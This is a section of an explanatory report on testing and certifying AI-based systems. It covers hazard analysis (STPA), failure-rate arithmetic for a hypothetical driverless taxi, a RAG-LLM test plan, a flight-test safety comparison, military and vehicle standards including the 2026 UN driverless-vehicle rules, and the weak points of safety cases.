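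None of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, so engineers can start from hazards already known in other industries and focus on how AI might cause them. Walsh and Schulker suggest that unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and remedies are more likely to be specific to AI.

The 100 cases cannot show how often AI causes harm, or which harms are most common in real use, because somebody had to notice each event, connect it to an AI system and report it. Injuries on public streets are easier to notice than benefits that a person never knew she should have received. The same problem affects the school bus cases. Austin had cameras on every bus, while the Los Angeles school district told Blad that it had no documented incidents. That could mean Waymo's cars behave better in Los Angeles, or that fewer people there were recording them.

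Individual cases are better evidence of how failures happen. One incident is enough to show that a wrong answer from a remote worker can send a waiting car past a school bus, even if that never happens again.

Walsh and Schulker also used CAST to examine software that American hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care program. Its developers wanted to predict medical need, but they trained it to predict future costs from insurance claims. Some groups of patients use less medical care than they need, so their claims make them look healthier than they are. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile joined the program automatically, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. A later comparison found that Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

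The model could have done perfectly on a test of how well it predicted costs, because the mistake was choosing costs as the target. Walsh and Schulker also trace the harm through the rest of the hospital. Administrators approved a model they did not understand, doctors trusted it or shared its bias, and neither they nor the engineers received information on how its outputs affected different groups.

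Only one of the four recommendations changes what the model predicts, for example by replacing costs with the number of active chronic conditions. The others are to include medical experts and a wider range of people in design reviews, to publish anonymised results, and to consider giving the model a smaller role, such as checking doctors' decisions. These are sensible, but a statistical comparison of patients had already revealed the disparity before the analysts began, and CAST helped to explain it.

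Hospitals will need more comparisons of this kind to judge the remedies. Walsh and Schulker warn that giving doctors the final decision helps only if the doctors do not share the model's bias. A hospital can check whether they do by comparing how sick patients are in two groups, those its doctors accept and those they turn away.

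## How standards and test plans combine the two

Engineers can use a hazard analysis to decide what to test and how good the result has to be. They turn each hazard into a safety constraint, each constraint into a measurable requirement, and each requirement into a test with a target.

### From a hazard to a test

One of the taxi's hazards is that it is heading for a person and is too close to stop. The matching constraint is that it must brake in time for anyone who steps into its path. To make this measurable, the company has to decide how often the taxi may fall short. Suppose it allows at most one collision with a pedestrian per million trips. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

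Testing the whole taxi against that figure would take about 3 million trips without a collision. The analysis can reduce the work, because it sets out what has to go wrong first. Someone has to step out in front of the taxi, which happens on one trip in ten. The vision model has to miss that person. Then a separate radar brake, which acts as a guard, has to miss the person too, and it does so once in 1,000 times. If the model misses a share *m* of the people who step out, the company needs

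0.1 × *m* × 0.001 ≤ 0.000001

so *m* can be as high as 0.01, or one in 100. By the formula for failure-free testing, 299 staged crossings without a miss are enough to support that. The radar brake needs its own test of 2,995 clean trials, and the company can count how often people step out from its driving logs. Together the two tests take about 3,300 trials instead of 3 million.

Splitting the test in two does not weaken the conclusion, provided that the parts fail independently and the logs are accurate. If the taxi hits people more than once per million trips, at least one of the two parts must fail more often than its limit allows, and that part had at most a 5% chance of completing its test without a failure.

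The company could also divide the target differently. If it used a cheaper brake that misses one person in 100, the model could miss no more than one in 1,000. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off among the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

The 299 trials have to be crossings, because hardly anyone steps out during ordinary driving and a score from it would not support the figure. An average over all crossings can also hide a much higher miss rate at night, so the National Academies favour separate error rates for each scenario, with lower rates where the harm would be worse. If the company wants at most one miss in 100 in each of ten scenarios, its testers need 299 crossings without a miss in each, or 2,990 in all.

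Some constraints can be checked without measuring a failure rate. For example, the hospital's sepsis screen had to display a message when it had no current prediction. A tester can check this by unplugging the sensor and waiting a few minutes, and a programmer can check the code that produces the message.

### When the model and the guard fail together

The saving depends on the brake being as good at catching the model's errors as it was in its own test. Suppose testers tried the brake on mannequins in an open car park. On the street, the vision model mostly misses people who step out from behind parked vans, and the vans hide them from the radar as well. If the brake misses one in ten of the people whom the model misses, the collision rate is

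0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one per 10,000 trips. That is 100 times the target, although both parts passed their tests.

The company therefore has to test the brake on errors that the model actually makes. To support a miss rate of one in 1,000, the brake must catch all of 2,995 such errors. The model makes one error per 100 crossings, so collecting them takes about 300,000 crossings. Testing the model and brake as a pair takes about the same number, because the pair is allowed to fail only once in 100,000 crossings. Dividing the target differently between the model and brake doesn't help either, because a better model makes fewer errors to test the brake on.

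Most of the reduction from 3 million trials to 3,300 came from assuming independence, which earlier experiments on separately written programs give little reason to expect. Staging crossings instead of waiting for them to happen reduces the number of trials tenfold without that assumption.

A smaller joint test is still worth running because it would expose a large mistake with relatively few crossings, although it would not establish the target. If the brake misses one in ten of the model's errors, the pair fails once in 1,000 crossings, and about 3,000 crossings without a failure would rule that out. The company could also leave more margin by requiring the model to pass 30,000 crossings without a miss. The taxi would then meet its target even if the brake caught only nine in ten of the model's errors. Or the company could add a safeguard that does not have to detect anyone, such as a low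 speed limit beside parked vans.

Two parts of a system generally need to be tested together when the same conditions can make both fail, even if one of them is a person acting as a safeguard. A remote assistance agent mainly sees scenes that the car's software could not interpret, which are probably harder than average for a person too. The agents' error rate on ordinary pictures of school buses would therefore be a poor predictor of their error rate on requests from cars.

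### Test plans built on hazard analysis

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses STPA to plan tests for the US defence department. Its example is a fictional tool that searches a collection of documents and uses what it finds to write answers for intelligence analysts. Charnetzki and Pomales reduced the hazards to six scenarios, drawing partly on Schulker's earlier analysis of a similar system. AI experts rate how likely each scenario is for technical reasons, mission experts rate how much it would matter, and testers use both ratings to choose what to test first.

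| Hazard scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor answer goes unnoticed | High | High | Users, the tool's answers, the document search, the language model |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Safeguards, the tool's answers, the language model |
| A user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | Users |
| A user relies on the tool too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Users |
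| Someone uses the tool for unauthorised work | Low | Moderate | Safeguards, the tool's answers |
| A harmless question draws unacceptable content | Low | Low | The tool's answers, the language model |

For two of the six scenarios, the only suitable tests involve people using the tool, because no benchmark of the language model would measure whether an analyst can correct a bad answer. The plan also offers tests at several levels because government testers often have limited access to a supplier's model.

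Charnetzki and Pomales started from a standard set of scenarios because even experts find it hard to list hazards from scratch, and long lists overwhelm the managers who have to set priorities. However, a team given six ready-made scenarios may not look for others specific to its own work.

The case study contains no test results and no pass marks. A manager could set a pass mark using the same arithmetic as for the taxi. If the tool answers one question in 20 wrongly and analysts overlook one wrong answer in five, they accept a wrong answer to one question in 100. The rate at which analysts overlook wrong answers has to be measured on the tool's own mistakes, because analysts may easily spot a wrong date that a tester has planted but miss a fluent summary that leaves out the one report that contradicts it.

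Hazard analysis can also make the tests themselves safer. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) applied hazard analysis to a US Air Force flight test of a program that flies an aircraft in formation with a piloted one. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school had already written a safety plan in the usual way. Montes used STPA to write a second plan, which listed the unsafe control actions that could occur during each manoeuvre.

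| | Usual plan | STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or unsafe control actions | 3 | 392 |

Of the 46 preventive measures in the STPA plan, 28 were not in the students' plan. One of these addressed a control panel where the pilot entered the height difference between the two aircraft. The panel required one more digit than similar panels, and a pilot who forgot it would get a tenth of the intended separation, so Montes required the pilot to read the number aloud to the safety pilot. The students had one measure that he missed, a minimum height of 5,000 feet above the ground. His limits used height above sea level, which is less useful near mountains.

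The comparison is biased toward STPA, because Montes spent six times as long and had read part of the students' plan. He estimates that a well-prepared team would need about 40 hours. He also asked eight flight testers to compare the plans, and seven found his more informative, but they knew he had written it. With only eight people, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. Readers can still see for themselves that the missing digit was dangerous.

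The STPA plan did not give the overall level of risk that the Air Force's reviewers normally expect, and Montes left that problem for later work. His thesis is mainly about how to test without an accident. He does not work out how many flights the program would have to complete to show that it is safe.

### What the standards require

The American military standard MIL-STD-882 combines hazard analysis with rough numbers. Engineers identify hazards, assign each a severity category and a probability category, and read the level of risk from a table. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists revision E with its first change as the current version. According to slides from NDIA (2024), an American defence industry association, a review had found 62 gaps in the standard and might lead to a revision F. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (May 2026) still cites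 revision E.

The standard treats software separately. Engineers decide how thoroughly to analyse and test it based on how much it controls and how severe the consequences could be, without estimating how often it will fail.

European military rules place more weight on numbers. In *Implementation of STPA methodology into military jet aircraft certification process*, Pšenička, Fukalová and Lališ (2023) find that STPA can meet the rules' requirements for qualitative analysis but cannot satisfy the rules on its own, because the authorities also expect probabilities. They suggest attaching a reliability block diagram to selected loss scenarios. The diagram shows which parts must work for the system to work, and engineers use it with the parts' failure rates to calculate the system's reliability. Pšenička and colleagues warn that the results may be questionable for software and human behaviour,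 and recommend the method mainly for mechanical and electrical parts.

Even where the rules call for numbers, engineers often have none for the software. Pšenička and colleagues say that nobody can determine the probability that a single software function will fail. That claim seems too strong for modest targets. Testers ran tens of thousands of demands on the Sizewell B shutdown software, and testers could also check whether a vision model misses fewer than one person in 100. An aircraft maker that adds a learned component would do better to roughly measure its failure rate than to leave it out of the calculation.

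ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but cannot detect a cyclist against the low sun. Manufacturers must look for conditions that trigger such hazards and decide how much risk may remain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI components in vehicles. Developers derive a component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, then argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for all vehicles.

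UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case. According to the National Academies, every safety claim in the safety case needs supporting evidence and reasoning, including claims about design decisions and test procedures. They cite the third edition, from 2023, which added coverage of self-driving trucks.

International vehicle rules now include safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer must show that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring once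 the vehicles are in use. Simulators and other test tools must also meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. In a session report on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the drafts depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This approach suits a technology that changes quickly and is used in very different places, but it also means that authorities in two countries could reach different decisions from similar evidence.

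Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) quotes a UN official saying that several large car markets, including the United States, China and the European Union, have endorsed the rules. Endorsement does not immediately change national law. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, and NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft partly to inform any future American rules. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The dates may differ because UNECE adopted two legal instruments at once, a technical regulation and a separate regulation for approving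 vehicles.

| | Hazard analysis | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **MIL-STD-882E** | Required throughout the system's life | Categories of severity and probability, but no failure rate for software |
| **European military airworthiness rules** | Required, and STPA can supply the qualitative part | Probabilities expected, mainly for hardware |
| **ISO 21448** | Required for hazards that arise without a fault | The manufacturer sets and justifies them |
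| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Starts from the vehicle's safety requirements | The developer sets measurable requirements for the AI component |
| **UL 4600** | Required as part of the safety case | The manufacturer chooses measures and justifies them |
| **UN rules of 2026** | Part of safety management and the safety case | No single pass mark for safety |

### How a safety case can hide a weak link

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one is small enough for evidence to support it. The taxi company's case for its limit of one collision per million trips might look like this:

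| Claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| People step out on at most one trip in ten | Driving logs | Statistical |
| The vision model misses at most one in 100 of them | 299 clean crossings | Statistical |
| The radar brake misses at most one in 1,000 | 2,995 clean trials | Statistical |
| The brake works as well on people whom the model has missed | Engineers' reasoning about the sensors | Analytic |
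| The taxi has no other likely way of hitting someone | STPA of the taxi service | Analytic |

The hazard analysis explains why the company made these claims and not others, and the tests support some of them.

The fourth claim is the weak one. A reviewer could easily pass over it because it takes up one line among pages of test results and sounds reasonable to anyone who knows that cameras and radar work differently. If it is wrong, the taxi may hit people 100 times as often as the company says, even if every number in the document is correct. The problem can be even harder to see in a summary such as "The brake misses one person in 1,000", which omits that the people were mannequins in an open car park.

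Some statistical claims are weaker than they look. The National Academies discuss detectors that are supposed to recognise objects unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can hold back some unusual objects, test the detector on them and report an error rate. That rate applies on the road only if the held-back objects are representative of the new ones the car will encounter, and nobody can check this before the car is in use. A reader of a safety case could not tell from the figures alone that a 1% error rate for such a detector has weaker support than a 1% error rate for the brakes.

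The company also writes the case for its own product, and naturally looks for evidence in its favour. The National Academies recommend that a separate team plan the checks and collect its own test data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and treating agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are right. As with lists of hazards, agreement is weaker evidence if the teams have similar training. More simply, a reviewer can suppose each claim in turn is false and calculate what happens to the collision rate. For the taxi, this would quickly draw attention to the fourth claim.

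Monitoring can test assumptions that nobody could check in advance. The taxi company could run its first 30,000 trips with a safety driver at the wheel and record every time the model fails to detect someone. At the rates in the example, that would be about 30 people. If the brake stops the car for only nine in ten of them, the driver will probably have to intervene about three times. The company will then have to correct both the car and its safety case.
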